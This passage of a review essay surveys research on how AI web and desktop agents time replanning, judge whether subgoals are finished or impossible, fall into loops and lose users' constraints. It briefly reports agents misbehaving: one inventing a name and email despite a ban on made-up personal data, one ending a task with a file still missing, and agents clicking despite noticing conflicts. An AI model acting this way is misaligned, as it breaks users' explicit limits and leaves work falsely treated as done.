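*When to Re-Plan* (Chadha, 2026) varied how long a subgoal lasts, but in a system very different from a language-model web agent. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a small neural network with a slow module and a fast one, which reason by updating hidden states (lists of numbers) instead of writing text. Chadha added subgoals in the form of directions in the space of hidden states. The slow module issues a new direction every *P* steps, and this direction influences the fast module's updates until the next one arrives. Training rewards the fast module for moving in that direction.

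The network trained on puzzles made of coloured grids. Chadha measured its language-modelling loss, which is lower when the network predicts the symbols of the answer better. The loss was 1.640 without subgoals and rose to 1.674 with a new subgoal at every step. Holding each subgoal for two steps gave a loss of 1.638, and holding it for three gave the best result, 1.544. From three steps to eight, the loss stayed between 1.544 and 1.590. Chadha concludes that a stale subgoal does less harm than one that keeps changing.

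The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. Five repeat runs with three-step subgoals had an average loss of 1.595, with a standard deviation of 0.045. The worst run had a loss of 1.662, which is higher than the loss with no subgoals. Chadha reports repeat runs only for subgoals of three and four steps, so the finding that constant replacement is worse than no subgoals appears to rest on one run of each. The gap between the two is 0.034, less than the standard deviation of the repeat runs. All these losses are also from training data. On a separate set of puzzles, subgoals lowered the loss only from 2.316 to 2.308.

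This experiment tested puzzle-solving with hidden subgoals, not web browsing. A "step" is an update to the network's internal numbers, and each subgoal expires on schedule whether or not the network has achieved it. The experiment does suggest that constant switching might hurt because several steps may have to build on the same subgoal before it is useful. But it gives no reason to think a web agent should hold a subgoal for three clicks, and nothing in it corresponds to a search that returns no boots.

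### Training a model to choose when to plan

The intervals so far were all fixed in advance. Bratman and colleagues suggested that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to make a similar decision in a game.

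They define the advantage of planning as the expected improvement in future reward from replacing the old plan with a new one:

$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\big]$$

Here *c* is what the agent knows at step *t*, *p* is the plan, and *V* is the expected future reward from following that plan. The agent should replan only when this advantage outweighs the extra writing, the delay, and the instability of switching frequently between imperfect plans. The agent never calculates any of this explicitly, but training is meant to make it behave roughly as if it did.

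Paglieri and colleagues first compared planning schedules without training the model, using Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They prompted Llama-3.3-70B never to plan, to plan at every step, or to plan at fixed intervals. Planning every four steps earned the most reward. Planning at every step earned little more than never planning and used more than three times as much text as planning every four steps.

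In a second environment, where the agent had to find its way through a partly hidden network, it backtracked most when it planned at every step, but it also backtracked a lot when it never planned. Telling the model to plan "only when necessary" did not work reliably, because the model tended to plan either always or never.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, first on 1,024 games played by the larger model, which had planned at intervals of two to twelve steps, and then with reinforcement learning on Crafter. At each step, the small model could write a new plan before its action or write only the action, which left the old plan in force. This choice is close to an explicit decision to keep or replace the plan.

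| Model and training | When it plans | Average reward | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, example games, then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
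| 8B, example games, then reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The fully trained small model slightly outscored the larger one at its best interval and wrote 85% less text. Without the example games, the small model did worse when it was free to plan than when it didn't plan.

Even the trained model's timing was far from perfect. According to an LLM judge, it completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for good reason, up from 16% and 35% before reinforcement learning. It did neither with the remaining 39%.

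Other results in the paper limit how far the finding generalises. Without training, the 8B model did worse the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, did best in the hidden network when it planned at most about once. Penalising the trained agent for writing plans made it plan less but barely changed its score, which Paglieri and colleagues take as a sign that the model had absorbed much of the planning into its weights. The models are now old, and in Crafter, unlike in an online shop, hunger and monsters can make a plan obsolete at any moment. The study supports training an agent to time its own replanning, but a web agent would need its own training and might learn to replan much more or less often.

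### Checking on a signal instead of a clock

An agent can also wait for a reason to reconsider. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) applies the older theory to language-model agents and offers this approach as design advice rather than an experimental result. Once the system has adopted a plan, it continues through validated steps unless something triggers reconsideration, such as new evidence, a violated precondition or too much risk.

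In the calculation above, good triggers would remove most checks of a subgoal that is still sound, and therefore most false alarms. But they can miss a subgoal that is failing without any obvious sign. If an agent scrolls through a long list that contains no suitable boots, every scroll works, so no trigger fires. A sensible compromise is to combine triggers with an occasional scheduled review. SuperBrowser comes close to this, although its only trigger for an early review is a signal that the task may be complete.

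The older idea of an agent with persistent intentions, rules for reconsidering them, and the authority to change method during a task still seems to be rarely implemented in full. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared historical architectures with dozens of modern systems and found none that combined all three.

The clearest reason to reconsider a subgoal is that the user has changed the request midway. In *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, Chowdhury (2026) studied which finished work an agent should then keep, repair or discard. The agents in the study called software tools instead of browsing. One method used a language model to judge each finished step separately. The other used the model once, to identify what kind of change the user had made, and ordinary code then worked out the consequences for every step.

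On a set of travel tasks, GPT-4o recovered 44% of the possible savings when asked step by step. When asked once, it recovered all of them for requests in standard wording and 90% for paraphrased requests. On artificial plans with more complicated dependencies, it recovered 28% when asked step by step and 100% when asked once. The step-by-step method also reused 30 outdated results on these plans.

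Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule can be both safe and as efficient as possible if it uses only a step's own condition and whether the user changed it. For example, if the user decides to buy sandals instead of boots, the delivery date that the agent confirmed for the boots becomes useless, even though the Friday deadline has not changed. Asking about each step can still work well. On a third set of tasks, where the user's change conflicted with one finished subgoal, this method recovered 98.5% of the possible savings, with one wrong answer in 150 cases.

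## Can agents tell when a subgoal is finished, stuck or impossible?

The calculation in the last section assumed a check with a known error rate. Real agents have to judge their own progress, and some judgements are much harder for them than others. The most detailed evidence comes from OSWorld-Pro, a study of desktop agents that Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA released in September 2026.

### Four labels for every step

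OSWorld-Pro has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals. One task asks for a workbook of quarterly figures with a chart, then a report with a table of those figures, then slides that reuse the chart. Wang and colleagues recorded models attempting the tasks, averaging about 55 steps per attempt, and had people label every step. This took over 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels, four per step. The labels record which subgoal the step targets, if any, and that subgoal's feasibility, progress and completion. A subgoal counts as feasible if the agent could still complete it in this environment by taking the right actions. Only the step that first achieves a subgoal counts as completing it.

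A missing file, a bug or a restriction of the test computer can make a subgoal infeasible. Inventing a substitute for the missing file does not make the subgoal feasible again. Rechecking something already confirmed does not count as progress. If the boots agent reopened the size menu just to check that 42 was still ticked, the step would target g2, which is feasible, but would neither advance nor complete it.

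A reviewer labelled each run before seeing the annotator's labels. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.99 for target, 0.94 for completion, 0.87 for progress and 0.85 for feasibility. People agree well on all four, but they too find feasibility the hardest to judge.

### How long do agents persist?

Wang and colleagues then ran 14 models on the tasks, with a limit of 250 steps, and used an LLM judge to label the runs. The table shows the average number of steps some of the models spent on a subgoal, by outcome.

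| Model | Completed | Feasible but not completed | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.1 | 18.6 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.1 | 12.5 | 20.2 |
| Minimax M3 | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |

An agent that could recognise impossibility would drop infeasible subgoals sooner than difficult ones, but 11 of the 14 models spent longer on the infeasible ones. GPT-5.6 Sol was the quickest model on the subgoals it completed, yet it spent more than twice as long on infeasible subgoals as on feasible ones that it failed. Agents sometimes leave a feasible subgoal early because they wrongly think they have completed it, which may explain part of the difference by lowering the times for failed feasible subgoals (the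 middle column).

Wang and colleagues interpret Opus 5's 9.5 steps as a sign that it quickly recognizes infeasible subgoals. That may be right, but Opus 5 took about as many steps on the feasible subgoals it failed, so it might stop after ten or so steps without progress, whatever the cause. This would still be a decent policy for a model that completes 86% of feasible subgoals.

The last column is also the least certain. In the runs that people labelled, agents attempted only about 56 subgoals that turned out to be infeasible, so one run with 200 extra steps would raise a model's average by three or four steps. To the extent that the LLM judge decided which subgoals were infeasible, its considerable errors also affect the column.

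Averages also leave out some odd behaviour. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but got stuck several times, once for 59 steps, doing things unrelated to the goal. A benchmark that scored only the finished files would have counted this run as an ordinary success.

### Why is impossibility harder to recognise than completion?

To choose their judge, Wang and colleagues compared labels from models with labels from people. They used only GPT-5.6 models because the others could not handle requests with hundreds of screenshots. The scores are macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, so a judge gains little by always giving the more common answer.

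| Label | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 98.4 | 97.0 | 94.5 |
| Feasibility | 91.6 | 61.9 | 67.5 |
| Progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 69.5 |
| Completion | 97.6 | 94.3 | 67.8 |

With enough reasoning, the best judge nearly matches people on completion, but it is far behind them on feasibility. Its feasibility score of 61.9 is not impressive, since a judge that called every subgoal feasible would score about 46. More reasoning made feasibility judgments worse. GPT-5.6 Sol called the subgoal infeasible in 9.7% of cases without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning, compared with 15.3% for people.

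Some of this gap may come from the instructions. The annotators had detailed rules, including one that counts a step with no target as infeasible, while the judge had to give a yes or no on feasibility without a definition of it. But the judge's prompt didn't define completion either, and the judge assessed completion well.

A better explanation is that agents need different evidence to tell whether a subgoal is finished than to tell whether it is impossible. A finished subgoal usually leaves a visible sign, such as a filter marked as active, while an impossible one leaves only repeated failures, which could equally mean that the agent has not yet found the right method.

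Suppose that an agent is 80% confident that a shop has a size filter, and that the filter could be in any of ten places with equal probability. In general, with prior confidence *p* and *n* places, the probability that the filter exists after the agent has looked in *k* of them without finding it is

$$P(\text{exists} \mid k \text{ misses}) = \frac{p\,(1-k/n)}{1-p\,k/n}$$

After five misses, the agent should still be 67% confident that the filter exists, and after nine it should be 29% confident. If the filter does exist, one look in the right place is enough to confirm it.

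The agent also doesn't know *n*, the number of possible places. If there are 20 instead of ten, it should still be 69% confident after nine misses. This might be why reasoning makes feasibility judgements worse. A model that thinks longer may come up with more ways the subgoal could still work, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

An agent can easily recognise that a subgoal is finished only if the page shows the true result. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers altered web environments to make tasks harder, then classified 1,841 failed runs by six text-based agents. In 62% of those runs, the agent had accepted a misleading sign of success. The share will be lower on ordinary websites, which haven't been altered to cause failures, but a shop page can easily show "added" when the wrong size is in the basket.

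### Judging a record is not the same as acting

Unlike an agent, the LLM judge in OSWorld-Pro received the list of subgoals and the whole run at once, so it could use step 40 to interpret step 20. Its score of 94.3 on completion means that the record usually contains enough evidence to tell whether a subgoal was finished, but the agent may not have noticed that evidence at the time.

The agent's one advantage is that it can open the menu and look. But an agent can also notice a problem and carry on regardless. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single phone screens with impossible instructions, where the correct response was to terminate. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as clicking a delete button to save a file, and others conflicted with the screen, such as clicking the red button when every button was blue.

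GPT-5 terminated the task for 4% of the self-contradictory instructions and 1% of those that conflicted with the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 31% and 12%, respectively. Some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and then clicked anyway.

A short prompt to check feasibility before acting raised GPT-5's rates to 51% and 48%, with no loss on feasible instructions. So GPT-5 could recognise many of these conflicts but did not normally check for them, or did not act on those it detected.

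Huang and colleagues also altered the internal activity of the open model Qwen3-VL-32B. When this activity resembled the pattern they had recorded for impossible instructions, they shifted it towards the pattern for terminating. On instructions that conflicted with the screen, the model correctly terminated 7% of the time at first, 37% with the prompt and 71% with both the prompt and the intervention. Its success on feasible instructions fell by only one point. These are older models, and the evidence of impossibility was either in the instruction or on the screen. Impossibility is harder to recognise when, for example, a filter might be in an unopened menu.

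Newer agents can still recognise that a task is unfinished and end it anyway. In tests by Kerboua and colleagues, GPT 6.1 Sol had to create six files in an online drive. It wrote all six on its own machine, then ended the task with a message acknowledging that one was still missing from the drive.

Making agents quicker to declare a subgoal impossible would also make them more likely to give up on achievable ones. In the same tests, Claude Opus 5.5 had to publish a page called "my summer vacation" in Notion, a note-taking application. It concluded that the page did not exist and stopped. The other agents found the page and published it.

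### Loops in the browser

Repetition is the clearest sign that an agent is stuck. In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small, four-billion-parameter model to browse from screenshots, then sorted 100 of its runs on Online-Mind2Web by outcome.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Click loop: at least four clicks on the same spot while nothing changes | 29% |
| Back loop: at least three uses of "go back" | 22% |
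| Scrolling: at least five scrolls in a row at the end | 20% |
| Clean finish | 11% |
| The website blocks the agent | 9% |
| The 30-step limit runs out without any of these patterns | 8% |
| No action at all | 1% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model lacks feedback more than skill, because it does not detect that its last action had no effect. That seems right for the click loops. The back loops are less clear because they may be normal browsing. A shopper who opens three pairs of boots and returns to the results each time has also gone back three times. The 11% rate of clean finishes is also hard to reconcile with the model's 33% success rate on the full benchmark. Either the sample was unusually bad, or some successful runs were classified as failures.

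Larger models also loop. Of the 102 failed GPT 5.5 runs that Gan and colleagues examined, 32 failed mainly because the agent scrolled up and down without learning anything new. Another 12 failed because it repeated actions or searches, or circled between pages. Together, these loops account for 43% of the failed runs.

In Gan and colleagues' study, the agent estimated that its first two actions advanced the task by 24 and 19 percentage points on average, and its sixth by only 4. In 40 failed runs that used up all 25 actions, the highest progress that reviewers could verify averaged 56%. Gan and colleagues recommend treating a plateau after a fast start as a signal to check for completion or change strategy. This would be easy to build, but it would also give a false alarm whenever the last part of a task is just slow.

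A stricter definition makes loops easier to count. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, a Google study mostly of agents that call software tools, mark step *t* as looping if the agent repeats an earlier action exactly and gets exactly the same result:

$$s_t = 1 \iff (a_t, o_t) = (a_i, o_i)\ \text{for some } i < t$$

By this definition, an agent is looping if it scrolls back to the top of a long list of boots and down past the same ones again, but not if it keeps scrolling down to boots it hasn't seen yet.

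Agents sometimes loop because they forget what they have already done. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29% of tasks when it had its full history and in 57% when it worked from a summary. Chen and colleagues then deleted the record of the model's latest action at 300 points in these runs. The model repeated that action 49% of the time, compared with 3% when the record was kept.

Forgetting doesn't fully explain the loops, because in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated an action that was still in its context word for word. Explicitly listing past actions in the summaries hardly helped, and the model still looped in 52% to 63% of tasks.

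Chen and colleagues therefore paired each of the model's looping actions with the first different, non-looping action that followed it in the same run, and trained the model to prefer the second. With summaries, this cut the share of tasks with loops from 57% to 6% and the average number of steps from 15 to under 5, but the success rate only rose from 25.1% to 25.9%. The success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%. On 830 web research questions, a version of the small model trained on more varied examples looped in 1% of cases instead of 22%, with no change in accuracy. Loops often seem to be a symptom of failure rather than its cause, so training a weak model to stop repeating itself saves time but may not help it find an action that works.

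An agent can also detect a loop and then re-enter it. In a log from *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a coordinating component told a browsing component to choose Colombia in the US Postal Service's price calculator. The browsing component clicked the country field twice without selecting anything. The coordinator wrote "loop, no progress", but its new plan was to restart the same calculator.

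Some agent software doesn't check for loops. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes a "progress check failure", in which repeated calls change nothing and the program neither stops nor tries another approach. This fault belongs to the study's largest group, which accounts for 104 of 335 failures and also includes faults such as feeding the model more text than it can read.

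*CANDID* (2026) adds such a check to desktop agents in two stages. Fixed rules flag a possible loop if the agent keeps acting on nearly the same spot, keeps scrolling or waiting, repeats a reply, or alternates between a few actions. The software then asks the model whether its next action would continue a loop without progress. This second stage is useful because four clicks on "next page" trigger the same rules as four clicks on a dead button. Its weakness is that it relies on the judgment of the same model that may be looping.

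Repetition can also come from impatience. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks*, retry loops made up 7% of all failures but 25% of failures on tasks that tested patience, probably because agents mistook a slow page for a failed action.

### Scoring progress with a checklist

Another way to detect a stuck agent is to have a separate model score its progress. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, trained a model that first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals, usually three to five. For each action the agent proposes, it writes feedback and labels every item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The score uses the probabilities that the model assigns to these labels. With *L* items on the list, it is in essence

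$$r(o,a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\Big]$$

Suppose the boots checklist has four items. The search is almost certainly done (0.9 for "Yes", 0.1 for "In Progress"), the filtering is probably under way (0.2 for "Yes", 0.6 for "In Progress"), and the other two items are certain to be "No". The four items contribute 0.95, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the score, which is their average, is about 0.36.

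In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions at each step and the software carried out the one that a separately trained scorer rated highest. This raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on WebArena-Lite from 23.6% to 34.5%. When GPT-4o-mini scored its own proposals, its success rate was 24.2% with a checklist and 15.8% without one. So the checklist helped, but most of the gain came from training a separate scorer. In another experiment, the agent revised an action whenever its score dropped below that of the previous step, which raised the success rate to 27.9%.

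Kim and colleagues also compared 30 successful runs with 30 failed ones. The scores rose steadily in the successful runs and stayed fairly flat in the failed ones. A flat score is therefore a plausible sign that an agent is stuck, but the comparison came after the runs had ended, so it does not show how early a system could detect the problem. The scorer sometimes gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the answer one step later.

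The three labels don't distinguish a subgoal that the agent has not started from one that it can never complete, because both are scored "No". Worse, the checklist sometimes included a filter that the website did not have, so the scoring itself created an impossible subgoal and may reward the agent for pursuing it.

### Have loops become rarer?

Agents can probably tell when a subgoal is finished, stuck or impossible, but the evidence is indirect. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models on 169 tasks in phone apps, with a limit of 15 actions. Loops occurred in about 65% of failed runs, but also in 21% of successful runs when the instructions were detailed and 27% when they were brief.

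In runs that contained a loop, GPT-5.6 Sol spent a somewhat smaller share of its steps looping than GPT-5.5 did. With detailed instructions, it spent 39% of its steps looping, compared with 45% for GPT-5.5. With brief instructions, the figures were 47% and 52%. This measure leaves out runs without loops, so it doesn't show how often each model got into one. But GPT-5.6 Sol completed about 64% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only about half. Since loops are much more common in failed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol probably looped in fewer runs.

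On OSWorld-Pro, a model can become much better at completing subgoals without becoming quicker to abandon infeasible ones. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 29% of feasible subgoals in version 3.6 and 55% in version 3.8, but the number of steps it spent on an infeasible subgoal rose from 12.5 to 32.7. Anthropic's Opus models did become quicker to abandon infeasible subgoals, spending 32.2 steps in version 4.7, 12.1 in version 4.8 and 9.5 in version 5.

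These comparisons come from phones and desktops. The browsing studies can't show a trend because each covers a different model and defines loops differently. Kerboua and colleagues give examples of particular failures in newer models but don't report how often those models loop.

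## Why do agents lose the user's constraints?

An agent can correctly judge when each subgoal is complete and still buy the wrong boots, because a subgoal usually includes only part of the user's request. For example, "Narrow the results to size 42" is complete once the filter is active, whatever the boots cost. The user's limits on price and delivery date have to remain available in the original request or the agent's notes until the agent reaches the pages that show those details.

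The more constraints a user gives, the more likely the agent is to miss at least one. If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each constraint, independently of the others, it will meet all four constraints on the boots (waterproof, size, price and delivery date) only 66% of the time. With ten constraints, the figure falls to 35%.

### How a constraint disappears

A planner can leave a constraint out when it splits the task. Suppose the user needs waterproof boots by Friday, and the planner writes "search for waterproof boots in size 42", "sort by price", "open the cheapest pair" and "place the order". None of these steps includes the deadline, so the agent can complete them all and still order boots that arrive on Monday. The risk is probably greatest in designs like Agent-E, where only the planner has the whole task.

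An agent can also lose track of a constraint that is still in its text when the history grows long. The request for boots is 14 words long. According to *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026), the accessibility tree of one page is often 20,000 to 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the agent receives one at every step. The paper argues that this causes drift well before the model reaches its input limit, because the agent has to process everything on the page, relevant or not. By the time the boots agent reaches the checkout, "by Friday" may be several hundred thousand tokens back.

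Sometimes the agent still has the constraint but stops treating it as binding because the shop offers a near match. After 20 steps of searching for waterproof boots within the user's budget, it may treat "water-repellent" boots for 115 euros as a success, or waterproof ones that are over budget at 129. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case, in which a contact form asked for a name and an email address. The instruction forbade inventing personal information, but the agent made up both, assuming that placeholders were acceptable. The paper classifies this as a false assumption, not as forgetting.

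Finally, a new subgoal can replace the text that stated the constraint. When the filter returns no boots, the agent's note may change from "find waterproof boots, size 42, under 120 euros" to "try searching for rain boots". If the software then shortens the history to only the latest note, it drops the price limit.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that manages software releases instead of browsing. The agent was told to prepare the reversal of a failed release but not to carry it out. The researchers compared runs that differed only in how the history represented this prohibition. The agent took the same first two steps in each run, but its behaviour diverged at the third, once the prohibition was missing.

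Wang, Bai and their co-authors call the loss of a constraint "catastrophic forgetting". They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, robot and database tasks, and found that planning and memory failures dominated as the tasks grew longer. An LLM judge assigned the causes, sometimes several to one run. When a forgotten constraint leads to a bad plan, Wang and colleagues recommend tracking constraints explicitly instead of training the model on more plans. The categories are somewhat loose, since two human annotators agreed only moderately on 40 runs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61).

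### What a long history does to a web agent

The most direct test on real websites is *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, which takes 56 tasks that a web agent had already completed and splits each in half. The second half leaves out a detail that appears only in the first. For example, after a search for hotels near an airport, the user might ask for restaurants near "that airport".

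Between the two halves, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. They also moved the browser to the page where the last unrelated task had ended. The agent therefore had to retrieve the missing detail from the history and return to the right website.

Without the unrelated records, the models completed 40% to 50% of the tasks. At 150,000 tokens, o4-mini's success rate fell from 46% to 21%, and GPT-4.1's from 44% to under 3%. The table shows how the runs ended, for all lengths combined.

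| Model | Success | Stuck in a loop until the step limit | Still progressing at the step limit | Ended too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 31% | 17% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 44% | 33% | 7% |
| Llama 4 | 27% | 21% | 40% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 34% | 43% | 19% | 3% |

The mix of failures did not clearly change with the length of the history. Many of the agents described as "still progressing" were exploring the wrong part of the website or a different site, so that description overstates their progress.

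In some of the runs that ended early, the agent had clearly lost a constraint. One task was to find cruises from Miami to the Bahamas on the website of Carnival, a cruise company. The agent used the right website but dropped the route, searched for cruises in general, and stopped. The boots agent would make the same mistake if it returned to the right shop but searched only for "boots".

More often, the agent lost track of the whole task. For example, an agent asked to find the park map of Six Flags in Mexico might continue an unrelated Yelp search for restaurants, because that was the last task in its history. Claude 3.7 returned to the right website in 52% of runs and completed the task in about half of those. That is close to its success rate without the unrelated records, so its main difficulty seems to have been getting back to the right website. GPT-4.1 returned in only 28% of runs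 and completed the task in a quarter of those, so it had trouble even on the right website.

One proposed remedy, "implicit RAG", uses a separate model call before each action to summarise whatever in the history matters for the current subtask, then adds the summary to the prompt. At 150,000 tokens, it brought modest gains for Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, but success rates stayed low. In a few runs, the agent continued the last unrelated task even though the summary contained the right information.

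These results probably overstate how easily an agent forgets an ordinary request. The software normally repeats the user's request in every prompt, but here a detail was deliberately left out of the second instruction, much like in "buy the boots we looked at last week". The models also date from early 2025.

### Is it the length, or the habit?

As an agent's history grows longer, the instruction gets further back and the agent sees more examples of its own behaviour. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. Their agents traded shares in a simulation and did not browse the web, but the task was structured similarly to working through subgoals.

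The agent's main goal was to reduce a portfolio's carbon emissions, but it first had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, which it had to check with a tool. Then it had to return to the main goal without a reminder, by buying low-emission shares and selling the others. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase and scored the ten steps that followed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after profit phases of 64 steps, and only occasionally failed to sell old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps. In general, the agents were worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones. A shopping agent making the equivalent mistake would search for the new product but leave the old one in the basket.

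To test the effect of distance, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift rose with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, 20 steps of comparing prices could make the boots agent less likely to start checking delivery dates, even with the request still in its context.

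The same explanation might account for a finding in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026). In a simulated software-debugging conversation, models had to follow three rules about what to do and five about what to avoid. As the conversation grew longer, they kept following the requirements but increasingly broke the prohibitions. The difference was significant in three of the four models with detailed data and absent in the fourth, Gemma 4 31B.

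One requirement was to begin each message with "STATUS:", so every message that did so gave the agent another example to copy, whereas obeying a prohibition adds no such example. If this carries over to shopping, an agent would lose "no leather" more easily than "send me a message when you find a pair". According to the study, visible obedience can also mislead someone who checks only for "STATUS:" into concluding that the agent is still following all the rules.

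### Knowing the goal without following it

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models. They measured drift at step *t* as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

Here *B*<sub>goal</sub> is the money in shares that suit the current goal, *B*<sub>other</sub> is the money in the opposite kind, and *B*<sub>total</sub> is the whole budget. The score is 0 if the whole budget is in shares that suit the goal and 1 if it is all in the opposite kind. With 60% of the budget in the right shares, 20% in the wrong ones and 20% uninvested, the score is 0.3.

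As long as the goal stayed the same, the newer models hardly drifted over 30 steps, even when messages in the simulation pushed them towards a competing goal. Agents had more trouble when they had to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then maximise profit for ten. The newer models consistently recognised the new goal, and most drifted little, but few followed it perfectly. Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with and without extended reasoning) did noticeably worse.

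The gap between stating the goal and following it widened when a model took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from the goal. Most models still named the right goal but did not fully follow it. They put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the low-emission shares they had inherited. After a 16-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently recovered within ten steps. After a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 did.

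Part of the drift may come from unclear instructions. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently once the prompt stated that the agent had to use its entire budget, including the shares it already held. Most other models improved only slightly or not at all. Menon and colleagues also ran a simulated emergency room, and the results suggested that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting. The trading results therefore don't predict how often a web agent will drift, but they are a reason to check what it does as well as what it writes.

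### When the user changes the request

In the cases so far, the agent should have kept to the user's original request. When the user changes the request midway, the agent should drop part of it. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. They used a language model to turn each request into an initial version and a later message, which together mean the same as the original. The message adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail. In the boots example, it might be "they must be black", "I meant size 43" or "forget the delivery date".

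The message arrived 60% of the way through the run, measured by the number of actions the model had taken when it wasn't interrupted. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 38%. The three open-weight models completed between 23% and 30%. Most successes came within ten actions of the message.

Without the message, Opus completed 13% of these tasks. When the message corrected a mistake, Opus completed more than half of the tasks with it, and almost no run succeeded without it. The message made less difference when it withdrew a detail, presumably because an agent that met the original, stricter request had often met the looser one too.

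The models clearly used the new information, but the study doesn't show how much the interruption itself hurt their performance. Measuring that would require a comparison with agents that had the full request from the start, because some of the failures would have happened anyway. In the tests with an added requirement, each model failed only one to five tasks that it had completed without the message.

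An agent can accept a change to its task without carrying it out. In one example, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when a message changed the starting point to Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route before answering. Zou and colleagues conclude that an agent has to update both the page and its final answer to match the new request.

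*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, covers more complicated changes to the user's constraints. It has 181 tasks with about seven constraints each. Some changes add a constraint, some replace one, and some apply only under a condition that the agent has to check on the website, such as "If daytime flights cost more than $150 extra, overnight flights are acceptable."

The timing also differs. Each change arrives when the agent reaches a stage that every successful run must pass through, such as seeing the first search results, so fast and slow agents receive it at the same point in the task.

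| Model | Tasks completed | Constraints met | Appropriate response right after a change | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.1% | 69.8% | 66.8% | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.5% | 73.5% | 69.4% | 33.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 39.2% | 60.4% | 68.4% | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.5% | 68.1% | 68.3% | 43.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.2% | 59.8% | 68.8% | 24.9 |

The models were almost equally good at responding right after a change, so differences in that ability can't explain why DeepSeek completed one and a half times as many tasks as GPT-6.1 Sol. One possible reason is that GPT-6.1 Sol, which took by far the fewest steps, sometimes stopped before it had received every change. The benchmark counts the constraints in an undelivered change as violated.

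The ranking at the top is also somewhat uncertain, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may have had an advantage. It was one of the models tested, but it also helped construct the tasks, determined when the agents had reached each stage, and judged the results.

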